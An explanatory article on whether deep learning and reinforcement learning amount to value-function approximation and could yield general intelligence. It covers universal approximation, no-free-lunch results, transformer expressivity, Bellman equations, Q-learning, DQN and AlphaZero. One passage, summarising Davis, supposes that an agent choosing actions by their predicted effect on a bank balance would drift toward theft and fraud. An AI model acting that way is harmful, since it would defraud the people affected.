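# Deep learning and reinforcement learning as value function approximation, and whether they can produce general intelligence

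## The claim and the terms it uses

Deep learning builds computer systems by adjusting the numbers inside a large formula until its outputs match a set of examples. Reinforcement learning improves decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Most of the prominent AI systems of 2026, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, use some combination of the two. A common claim is roughly that these systems are universal function approximators that minimise a cost, or maximise a value, over states, and that more of the same will lead to general intelligence.

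That description makes four claims, and each needs its own test:

1. The systems are universal function approximators. A function approximator is a formula with adjustable numbers that engineers tune until its outputs are close to those of a target function. "Universal" adds that a big enough formula of the right kind can get close to almost any target. This is a question for mathematics.
2. Engineers make the systems by minimising a cost. This is a claim about the manufacturing process.
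3. The cost or value attaches to states, meaning the situations in which a system may find itself. This is a claim about what the number measures.
4. The combination is a recipe for general intelligence. This is a forecast, and it depends heavily on what "general intelligence" means.

A system can satisfy one of these and fail the others. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares minimises a cost, but the line is far from universal because it can only represent linear relationships. By contrast, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, opens with a tic-tac-toe program that attaches values to states without a neural network. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the chance of winning from each board position, and after most moves it shifts the earlier position's estimate a little toward the later one's.

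### Networks, parameters and loss

Another of Sutton and Barto's examples is a mobile robot that collects rubbish and has to decide whether to search one more room or head back to its charger. To decide well, the robot first needs a prediction: how much charge will the trip back use? Suppose that three past trips of 10, 20 and 30 metres used 3, 4 and 6 per cent of the battery. The simplest model is a line,

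charge used = a + b × distance,

with distance in tens of metres. The numbers a and b are the parameters, and each choice of them gives a different line. Prince (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, describes a model in just this way, as a family of equations, and describes training as a search through the family for the member that best fits the data.

The search needs a measure of bad fit, which is the loss. A usual choice is to square each prediction's error and add up the squares. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, the line predicts 1, 2 and 3 per cent. Those figures are too low by 2, 2 and 3, so the loss is 4 + 4 + 9 = 17. Gradient descent then works out how steeply the loss changes with each parameter (here the slopes are −14 for a and −30 for b) and moves both a small step downhill. A step of one hundredth of the slope gives a = 0.14 and b = 1.3, and the loss drops to about 7.9. Many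 repetitions bring the parameters to about a = 1.33 and b = 1.5, where the loss is 0.17, the lowest that any line can reach on these three trips. The data stay fixed throughout while the parameters move, so the loss is a function of the parameters. (Strictly, as Prince notes, "loss" is the term for one data point and "cost" the total, but most of the field uses the words interchangeably.)

A line cannot bend. If the route passes over a ramp after 20 metres, the true relation gets steeper there and no choice of a and b will capture it. A neural network can. Prince's smallest example has one input x, one output y and ten parameters:

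y = φ₀ + φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + φ₃h₃, where each hᵢ = max(0, θᵢ₀ + θᵢ₁x).

The network computes three lines, replaces every negative value with zero, multiplies the three results by weights, and adds them up with an offset. Each clipped line contributes one bend, so the output can have up to four straight pieces. More units give more bends, which is the intuition behind the theorem that such networks are "universal". A deep network feeds the results of one layer of units into another, and large ones have billions of parameters, but the training procedure is essentially the one that fitted the line. It computes a loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Engineers then check the model on examples they held back, because a flexible formula can match its training data closely and still predict badly on new data.

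### States, actions and rewards

A second set of terms describes the robot's choice. The state is the information the robot uses to decide, such as its battery level and its distance from the charger. Its actions are to search another room or to go back. The reward is the score it receives at one step, for example 1 point for each piece of rubbish and −10 for a dead battery. The return is the sum of later rewards, often with distant ones counted less. If the next three steps bring rewards of 0, 1 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, the return over those steps is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for example "below 20 per cent charge, go back with probability 0.95".

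The main difference from fitting the line, where every trip came with its right answer, is that nobody gives the robot a list of correct decisions. The robot has to try actions and see what rewards they bring, and a reward may come long after the action that caused it.

Value functions are used because of this delay. The value of a state, written V, is the expected return if the robot starts there and follows a given policy. The Q-function, written Q, gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Rolling back to the charger earns no reward at any step, but the states along the way can have a high value because a charged robot goes on to collect more rubbish. Most methods for estimating values rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one state to the value of the next.

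A neural network in such a system can take in the state and output a probability for each action, which makes it a policy, or take in the same state and output an expected return, which makes it a value function. Both are function approximators, so the term "function approximator" alone could refer to either.

### How developers train a language model

A language model begins as a network with random parameters. In pretraining, developers feed it a very large amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network uses the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the loss is high when the actual next token had a low probability. Reinforcement learning follows, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the model as the policy. *Reinforcement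 Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides this later work into two kinds. In the first, people judge the model's answers, and developers commonly train a separate reward model on those judgments to supply the reward. In the second, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks the model's answers, for example by running tests on code or a proof checker on a proof. The gains from reinforcement learning can be large. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, the paper lists scores of 39.2 for the baseline model DeepSeek-V3 and 71.0 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after reinforcement learning. It also describes an open debate about how far verifiable rewards extend a model's reasoning beyond what it acquired in pretraining.

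### Where the description comes from

Each half of the common description has a respectable source. Deep learning textbooks present the subject as curve fitting. Prince defines machine learning as "fitting mathematical models to observed data". *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) advises readers to think of basic networks as "function approximation machines" rather than as models of the brain. Another textbook explains training in a chapter titled *Principles of curve fitting*, which calls linear regression "the mother of all neural networks". Outside computer science, Fernández-Villaverde's lecture slides for economists, *Deep Learning in Economics* (2025), explain a deep network as a series of geometric transformations that warp and flatten the data until the function left to approximate is simple.

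The part of the claim about the value of states comes from reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto write that the central role of value estimation is arguably the most important thing the field has learned in six decades. They add that estimating values is not strictly necessary. Evolutionary methods, for example, run many fixed policies, keep the ones that earn the most reward, and vary those at random, without assigning values to states.

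So the common description combines two textbook accounts of different activities. Neither account equates the cost in the first with the value in the second. The textbooks also do not offer the description as a full explanation. Prince remarks that "no-one really understands deep learning", since it is not obvious why networks with more parameters than training examples should predict well on new data.

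### The dispute over the phrase

In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, a post published on 21 March 2024, the programmer Zack M. Davis drops the field's usual vocabulary and calls neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators". Davis (2024) argues that words like "training" suggest a wild animal that might turn on its keepers, and that people who know AI mainly from debates about its dangers tend to reason from that picture. The textbooks instead describe a technique for fitting statistical models. A line fitted by least squares does not contain a miniature version of squared-error minimisation, and Davis sees no reason to expect a network to contain a copy of its loss function.

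Davis thinks such systems could still do harm. A system that chose actions by their predicted effect on a bank balance would drift toward theft and fraud even if its approximator worked exactly as intended. Davis guesses that agents will come from people building them on purpose, with function approximators as parts. The Go program AlphaGo is an example of this design. One of its networks approximates the function from board positions to move probabilities, another approximates the function from positions to the outcome of the game, and a separate search procedure uses both.

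Many readers objected, although hardly anyone denied that networks approximate functions. Their most common complaint was that this description is too general to predict what a network will do. A tiger is a set of atoms in a volume of space, and a program is a list of bits, but nobody can predict what either will do from those descriptions alone. An agent, or a procedure that searches for good moves, can also be a function. This objection seems correct as far as it goes, and Davis had granted most of it in the post, where he conceded that a function approximator could in principle implement an agent. The remaining disagreement is about what to expect by default, which the word "function" cannot settle.

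Another reader wrote that deep learning looks more like a "computationally general, pattern-finding process" than like function approximation. This commenter pointed out that researchers have found grammatical structure and models of the world inside trained language models, which an account of inputs and outputs alone leaves out. The commenter also compared two problems. In the first, called sparse parity, the right output depends only on whether a few fixed positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. A tiny circuit computes this almost perfectly, yet in practice neural networks need to be exponentially large to learn it from slightly noisy examples. The second is predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which networks learned after people had tried for decades without success. If training simply found the simplest curve through the data, we would expect networks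 to succeed at the first problem and fail at the second. This contrast needs explaining, though the reason may have more to do with search than with simplicity. As a different commenter suggested, a small circuit can still be hard to find among a vast number of others that would explain the same examples.

The commenter went further and asserted that no one had rigorously computed any aspect of a deep network from first principles, except in toy settings. If so, the term "function approximation" wrongly suggests that deep learning has the guarantees of classical statistics. A reply called the assertion false and cited a method that let researchers tune training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and reuse them on one with 6.7 billion. The method came from a mathematical analysis of how a network's internal signals behave as the network gets wider. The first commenter answered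 that the derivation holds exactly only under assumptions that have to be confirmed in practice. The sweeping version of the assertion is harder to defend now. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of the important properties and statistics of training is emerging.

The quarrel is older among statisticians. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a joke glossary from the 1990s in which Rob Tibshirani mocked machine learning for renaming old statistical ideas. The post accepts that the joke is partly right but argues that a purely statistical view misses crucial aspects of deep learning's success.

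*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) makes the fullest recent case against the "just curve-fitting" view. It proposes that deep learning searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. One piece of evidence is a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers trained it on only a fraction of the possible pairs, perhaps 30 per cent. The network soon got all of those right but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, with the loss already near its minimum, it rather suddenly began to get the unseen pairs right too. An inspection of its parameters showed that this was because it had learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle and add them by adding angles. "Function approximator" describes the network both before and after that change, so the phrase cannot explain the difference between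 storing answers and computing them. Furman presents the wider proposal as a hypothesis, and grants that the known cases do not show that networks always learn this way or why gradient descent would find such solutions.

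## What "universal function approximator" guarantees

"Universal" refers to a family of theorems that mathematicians proved in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the version that people quote most often. It concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output:

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + α₂σ(w₂·x + θ₂) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + θ_N)

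Here x is a list of inputs, each between 0 and 1. G has much the same form as Prince's ten-parameter network, with weights w and α and offsets θ, but it uses a fixed curve σ instead of clipping at zero. Cybenko's curves are continuous and approach 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. For any continuous target function f of these inputs, and any margin of error ε above zero, some choice of N, weights and offsets gives |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every such x.

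The target function has to be continuous, the region has to be bounded, and the match is close but not exact. Nothing limits the number of units or the size of the weights, and both may have to grow as ε shrinks.

Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that universality comes from the layered structure rather than from one particular σ. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that these networks are universal exactly when σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree. If σ is a quadratic, for example, every unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and their sum is still a quadratic however many units there are. Prince's clipped lines are not polynomials, so they satisfy the condition.

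Some useful functions are not continuous. The cleaning robot's rule "below 20 per cent charge, go back" jumps at 20 per cent, and the output of a continuous network cannot jump. Cybenko proved a separate result for such decision rules. The network has to get some points near the boundary wrong, but enough units can make the total size of the region where it errs as small as we like.

### Building a function from bumps

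With one input and clipped lines, the theorem is simple enough to prove by construction. Three units make a triangular bump with its centre at c and a half-width of w:

bump(x) = [max(0, x − c + w) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − w)] / w

This is zero up to c − w, rises to 1 at c, and is back to zero from c + w onwards. We can approximate a target function between 0 and 1 by placing bumps with w = 0.1 at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and multiplying each by the target's value at its centre. Their sum equals the target at those eleven points and is a straight line between each neighbouring pair. Narrower bumps follow the target more closely, and for any continuous function on a bounded interval and any margin of error, some width is narrow enough.

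With two inputs, one layer can make a bump along each input. A unit in a second layer adds the two bumps, subtracts 1 and clips at zero, which leaves a small peak where both are high. Making this peak with a single layer is harder. Cybenko assumes that one-layer networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, so his proof doesn't show how to build the network.

The size of the construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the target's output changes by at most 0.1 when no input changes by more than 0.1. Dividing the region into cells 0.1 wide, and using the target's value at one point in each cell for the whole cell, then gives answers within 0.1 of the truth. This takes 10 cells for one input, 100 for two, and 10 billion for ten. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the same grid would need 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Real networks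 recognise such pictures with far fewer parameters, so they must rely on some property of pictures that the theorem leaves out. Mathematicians have proved that much smaller networks suffice when the target is very smooth, or when it combines simple functions of a few inputs each.

A grid with one stored value per cell is a lookup table, so lookup tables are universal approximators too. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials are as well. Cybenko notes that sines and exponentials would also work in place of the S-shaped curve. Kernel methods, which use a fixed measure of an input's similarity to known examples to make predictions, are also universal. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that they can be more flexible than any network that fits in a computer's memory. Universality therefore cannot explain why neural networks succeeded where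 these other methods did not.

### Finding the network, and finding enough examples

The theorem guarantees only that some network can represent the target. An engineer also needs gradient descent to find that network from a practical number of examples, and usually wants sensible outputs on inputs unlike the training data. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* warns that for most tasks, either no network of reasonable size exists, or one exists but may not be learnable.

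Noisy sparse parity, the problem from the dispute over Davis's post, shows how different these questions are. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and the same 10 positions, chosen secretly, determine every string's correct label. The label is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, but a random tenth of the labels given are wrong.

The rule is easy to represent with ten clipped lines. If s is the number of ones in the secret positions, then s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − … , continued up to max(0, s − 9), alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases, always giving the right label. Identifying the rule also takes little data. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, and each clean example rules out roughly half of the remaining candidates, so about 44 clean examples would identify the right one. With the noise, about 200 are enough.

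The difficulty is finding the right rule. On random strings, a rule that uses nine of the right positions and one wrong one agrees with the true rule exactly half the time, the same as a rule with no right positions. Getting closer to the answer does not lower the loss until the answer is nearly complete, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Without noise, a computer can find the rule by elimination instead, because each example is an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. This fails when the labels are noisy, because elimination combines many equations at a time and the wrong labels ruin the result.

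In other problems, there are too few examples. The slowly changing function of ten inputs described earlier shows why this matters. Its input region can be divided into 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cells 0.2 wide. If every example so far has had an output of 0, the function could rise to 0.1 or dip to −0.1 in the middle of any cell without an example and still fit the data. The data can't determine which, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes millions of examples, however good the search is.

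The theorem guarantees nothing outside the training region. A network of clipped lines continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. If the robot's training trips were all shorter than 30 metres and there is a ramp at 50 metres, its estimate for a 60-metre trip will not account for the ramp.

Sources differ on how poorly networks handle inputs far from their training data in practice. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, a network's outputs quickly stop making sense as inputs move away from that data. Wilson gives a counterexample in which a network predicts the angle of a face turned by 60 degrees after training only on distant angles. Two faces at similar angles can differ greatly in their raw pixels, but the network's inner layers can learn to represent them as similar. How far an input is from the training data therefore depends on the representation, which the network partly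 learns.

### No free lunch, and the preference for simple functions

If many functions fit the training data, a learning method has to favour some over others, a preference called its inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no bias is best for every problem. David Wolpert's 1996 version is a counting argument. Suppose a learner is given the correct yes-or-no labels for six of the eight three-bit strings. The other two can be labelled in four ways, and if all four are equally likely, any guess is right half the time on average. The same holds for any number of bits, so averaged over all possible labellings, every learner scores 50 per cent on unseen examples. A related theorem shows that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly.

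People have often cited these theorems as a reason to design a special method for each kind of problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that averaging over all possible labellings means averaging over noise. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Nearly all strings are almost impossible to compress, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But when the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from many fields, most sets of labels shrank well below their original size, even counting the size of the network as part of the compressed file.

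They also found evidence that networks lean toward simple answers:

- They turned tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel per column. Small networks of a type that engineers had designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels well.
- They measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to number sequences from arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and the larger versions of the model showed the effect more strongly.
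- Language models with random parameters, before any training, also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

Wilson shows that this behaviour does not require a neural network. His example is a polynomial of order 150, with coefficients w₀ to w₁₅₀ and a loss that adds a penalty to the misfit:

loss = misfit + γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + … + γ¹⁵⁰w₁₅₀², with γ > 1

Because the penalty rises with the order, the polynomial uses its high-order terms only when the data can't be fit well without them. It can fit pure noise perfectly, but on structured data the fit is a simple curve that predicts well. This partly answers Prince's puzzle about networks with more parameters than examples. How well a method predicts depends on which functions it is biased toward, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to that.

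The idea also has a mathematical form. With confidence 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is at most

training error + √[(L + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of examples and L grows with the compressed size of the trained model. For one network with millions of parameters, Wilson reports a guaranteed error below 16.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, on a standard test that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Random guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee applies after training, however. It explains why a compressible network predicts well, but not why training produced a compressible one.

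If polynomials can also have the right kind of bias, something else must set networks apart. Wilson's main candidate is representation learning. A polynomial or a standard kernel method multiplies a fixed set of features by adjustable weights, while a network also learns the features. Other methods can learn features too, and Wilson says it is not entirely clear why networks do it so efficiently.

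A preference for simple functions probably also doesn't fully explain what networks can learn, since the parity rule is extremely simple by Kolmogorov's measure and training still fails to find it. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which is that most standard networks do a bounded amount of computation on each input, and many short programs need more.

### Transformers and written steps

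That limit is important for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer passes a text through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every position combines information from other positions. There are also universal approximation theorems for transformers, which cover continuous functions on sequences of a fixed length and allow the network to be as large as necessary. A deployed language model, however, has to handle texts of very different lengths with the same network and therefore the same number of layers.

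Complexity theory studies this situation by asking what happens as inputs get longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers that answer directly place them inside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if the circuits may get wider with the input and may use gates that take majority votes. Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but few in sequence. Suppose someone keeps swapping five cups around, and the task is to work out from the list of swaps where each cup ends up. Most complexity theorists believe that fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size cannot do this for lists of every length, so a transformer that had to answer at once should fail on long enough lists.

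Writing out intermediate steps removes much of this limit. In a chain of thought, the model generates text before its answer and each new token becomes part of the next input, so the fixed stack of layers runs repeatedly. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap, which makes each step easy. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the model's power grows with the number of steps. If the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

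A transformer with no limit on steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. In the proofs, each generated token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, looks up what the machine last wrote there, and applies the machine's rule.

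These results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters. The researchers choose the parameters by hand, so the proofs do not show that training would find them. Real models can also take in only a limited amount of text, so no actual language model has the full power of a Turing machine. Still, the results show that a system that repeatedly applies a fixed function to its own output can do much more than a single application can. This contradicts the common argument that a language model cannot carry out long calculations because it is "just" a fixed function from input to output.

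### A claimed proof that human-like AI is infeasible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that a program for human-like behaviour may exist, and argue that nobody can feasibly find it by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect records of situations and of what people did in them, and with free access to any learning method, present or future. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

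probability that A's response to situation s is one a human might give ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that humans might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so the program only has to do better than guessing by a small margin ε(n). Ingenia also only has to succeed with some modest probability.

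The proof connects this task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples from a distribution of inputs and yes-or-no labels, the problem is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge range of problems believed to have none. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and if repeated attempts all failed, they would not be. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so a fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built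 in the near future will be a "decoy" that does not even approximate human behaviour.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof's error lies in its choice of samples. In the proof, the learning method gets samples from an arbitrary distribution (any that a computer can generate efficiently), but Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. It could do well on human data and fail on the artificial data, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every learnable-looking pattern, which computer scientists already knew. Guerzhoy also notes that one can replace "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, without changing any step of the proof. Yet networks have learned to classify those photographs.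 One can also substitute the task of telling bright images from dark ones, which is trivially easy.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as published. A repaired version would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn, even for a method whose inductive bias suits it. One possible route uses the fact that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including some, such as encryption, whose outputs are very hard to predict from their inputs. Guerzhoy replies that the data might also include the written intermediate steps, which could make the task much easier, and that it is not obvious that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. He claims only that the feasibility of human-like AI remains an open question.

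The theorem's low bar creates another problem. Van Rooij and colleagues intended it as a concession to Ingenia, but it also makes their conclusion easier to check. Language models already choose plausible continuations of human writing far more often than random guessing would, even after contexts of thousands of words. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that writing is a small part of human behaviour, or that performance would collapse on much longer inputs, but neither answer follows from the proof, which treats every kind of data alike.

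## What a value function is and how networks learn one

The universal approximation theorems cover almost any target function, so they don't specify which function a given system approximates. In much of reinforcement learning, the target is a value function. Nobody has a list of states with their correct values, so the system has to estimate the values from rewards, which makes training much less stable.

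### From the return to the Bellman equation

Let R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on be the rewards that an agent receives from now on. The return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. V(s) is the average of G from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the average when the agent takes action a first.

Every term after the first contains a γ, so we can write G = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …) = R₁ + γG′, where G′ is the return counted from the next state, s′. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

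V(s) = average of [R₁ + γV(s′)]

The average covers both the policy's choice of action and any randomness in the environment. Replacing G′ with V(s′) is valid only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's state left out its battery level, the same state could lead to a full bin or a dead battery, depending on how the robot got there.

The value of a state depends on the policy being followed, as well as on the rewards and the discount factor. Sutton and Barto illustrate the role of the policy with a hole of golf in which each stroke gives a reward of −1. The value of the tee is −6 for a player who uses only a putter, but −3 for a player who makes the best choices and needs only two drives and a putt.

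The best possible policy has its own version of the equation, in which the agent takes the best action instead of averaging over the policy's choices:

V\*(s) = maximum over actions a of the average of [R₁ + γV\*(s′)]

Q\*(s, a) = average of [R₁ + γ · maximum over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)]

An agent that knows Q\* can act perfectly by picking the action with the highest value, while one that knows only V\* also has to predict where each action leads. A computer can in principle solve these equations, since there is one for each unknown. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving its equations would take the fastest computers thousands of years, so in practice systems have to estimate values from experience.

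### Learning from the next estimate

Suppose an agent moves from A to B and from B to a goal, where it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. There are no other rewards, and γ is 0.9. The goal has a value of 0 because no reward follows it. The Bellman equation gives V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning finds these values without solving the equation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the old state part of the way toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state:

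V(s) ← V(s) + α[R₁ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves toward its target. With α = 0.5 and both estimates starting at 0, the first step, from A to B, leaves V(A) at 0 because the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The second step has a target of 1, so V(B) rises to 0.5. In the next episode, the target for A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(A) rises to 0.225.

| After episode | V(A) | V(B) |
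|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

After ten episodes the estimates are about 0.89 and 0.999. The reward's effect moves back one state per episode, so the first success doesn't change A's estimate. In a chain of a thousand states, the first state's estimate wouldn't change until the thousandth episode.

A Monte Carlo method instead waits until the episode ends and uses the actual return as the target. It would have raised V(A) to 0.45 in the first episode, but TD learning can make better use of limited data, as an example from Sutton and Barto shows. Suppose we have records of eight episodes and no discounting. One started in state X, moved to Y and ended with no reward. The other seven started in Y, and six of them ended with a reward of 1. The estimated value of Y is 6/8, or 0.75. The Monte Carlo estimate for X is 0, because the only episode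 that visited X earned nothing. The TD estimate is 0.75, because X always led to Y. The Monte Carlo estimate matches the recorded return from X exactly, but if the future depends only on the current state, the TD estimate should predict new episodes better.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the same idea to actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R₁ + γ · maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

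Because of the maximum, Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy even while the agent follows another one. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent has to walk past a cliff and takes a random step a tenth of the time. Q-learning correctly learns that the shortest path, along the edge, is best for an agent that never takes random steps, but this agent does, so it sometimes falls off. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. It learns a longer, safer path and earns more reward during training.

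Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the estimates are stored in a table with one entry for each state and action, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

### When a network replaces the table

A table is impossible for backgammon, let alone for camera images, so engineers use a network that takes in a state and outputs values. Its loss on one recorded step is the squared difference

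[R₁ + γ · maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

This loss resembles the one for the battery line, where the measured charge stayed fixed as the parameters changed. But the target now includes an output of the network being trained, so every update can change the target too. States also share parameters, so correcting the value of one state changes the values of others. Training programs usually treat the target as a constant when they compute the slope, so the procedure is not true gradient descent on any fixed loss.

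Sutton and Barto show how value estimates can diverge with a single parameter, w. The estimated value of one state is w, and the next state's is 2w. The step between them earns no reward. Suppose no later step does either, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 would be correct. If w starts at 10, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 20 = 18. This is 8 above its current estimate, so the update raises w to 10.8. But this also raises the second state's value to 21.6, which makes the next target higher still. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which is 1.08 here, so after 100 updates w is about 22,000. This growth occurs whenever γ is above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it.

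The estimates keep growing because the data contain only the first step. If the data also include the end of the episode, which follows the second state and has a target of 0, learning from that step multiplies w by 0.6. One pass over both steps then takes w from 10 to 10.8 and down to 6.48, and repeated passes bring it to 0. An agent that learns from its own current behaviour gets this correction because it also experiences whatever follows the second state. Data from a different policy may not include the correction.

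Sutton and Barto use the name "deadly triad" for the dangerous combination of function approximation, learning from one's own estimates (bootstrapping), and training on data from another policy (off-policy training). Engineers can avoid the instability by giving up any one of the three, but each is useful. Large problems need approximation, bootstrapping saves data and memory, and off-policy training lets a system reuse old experience. The instability can arise even when the approximator has enough expressive power. In another well-known example, seven states share eight parameters, which is more than enough to represent the correct values exactly, but the estimates still grow without limit.

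The triad can cause divergence but doesn't always. Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent mostly took the actions it rated highest, though nobody had proved that it couldn't diverge under those conditions.

### How DQN stabilised training

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. They trained a separate network on each of 49 games, using the same design and settings every time, and DQN played more than half of the games at a level comparable to a professional games tester.

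DQN used Q-learning with two main additions. The first was a replay memory, which stored up to a million recent steps and supplied random samples for training. Successive frames are very similar, so training on them in order would have fitted the network too closely to its latest experience. The second was a target network, a frozen copy of the Q-network that supplied the values in the targets. The program replaced this copy once every 10,000 updates, so those values stayed fixed between replacements. Mnih and colleagues also limited the error that any one step could contribute.

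DQN still had all three parts of the triad, and its replay memory guaranteed that some of the data came from older policies. The example with w and 2w shows why a target network alone doesn't prevent divergence. If the frozen copy has w = 10, training moves the live w toward 18. If w reaches 18 before the next refresh, the target then becomes 32.4, and w keeps growing by up to 80 per cent with every refresh. DQN worked well in practice but had no general guarantee of convergence. The replay memory and target network are still standard, and *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses both in its loss.

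### How AlphaZero combines values, a policy and search

The common description is closest to literally true for AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, trained by playing against itself, and beat the leading programs in all three games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had separate networks for moves and outcomes, but AlphaZero has a single network that takes a position and outputs both a probability for each legal move (the policy) and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game (the value).

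AlphaZero does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs a search, which made 800 passes per move during training. Each pass starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

score = average value found so far + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose that after 100 passes one move has P = 0.7, 80 tries and an average value of 0.1, while another has P = 0.3, 20 tries and an average of 0.2. With c = 1, the scores are about 0.19 and 0.34, so the search tries the second move next. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's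 moves. When the search ends, the program is most likely to play the moves with the most tries.

In effect, the search expands the optimal Bellman equation several moves ahead and uses the network's values for the positions where it stops. The search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone, so the network can learn from its choices. After each game, the training program adjusts the network to bring v closer to the final result and the policy's probabilities closer to the share of tries the search gave each move. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

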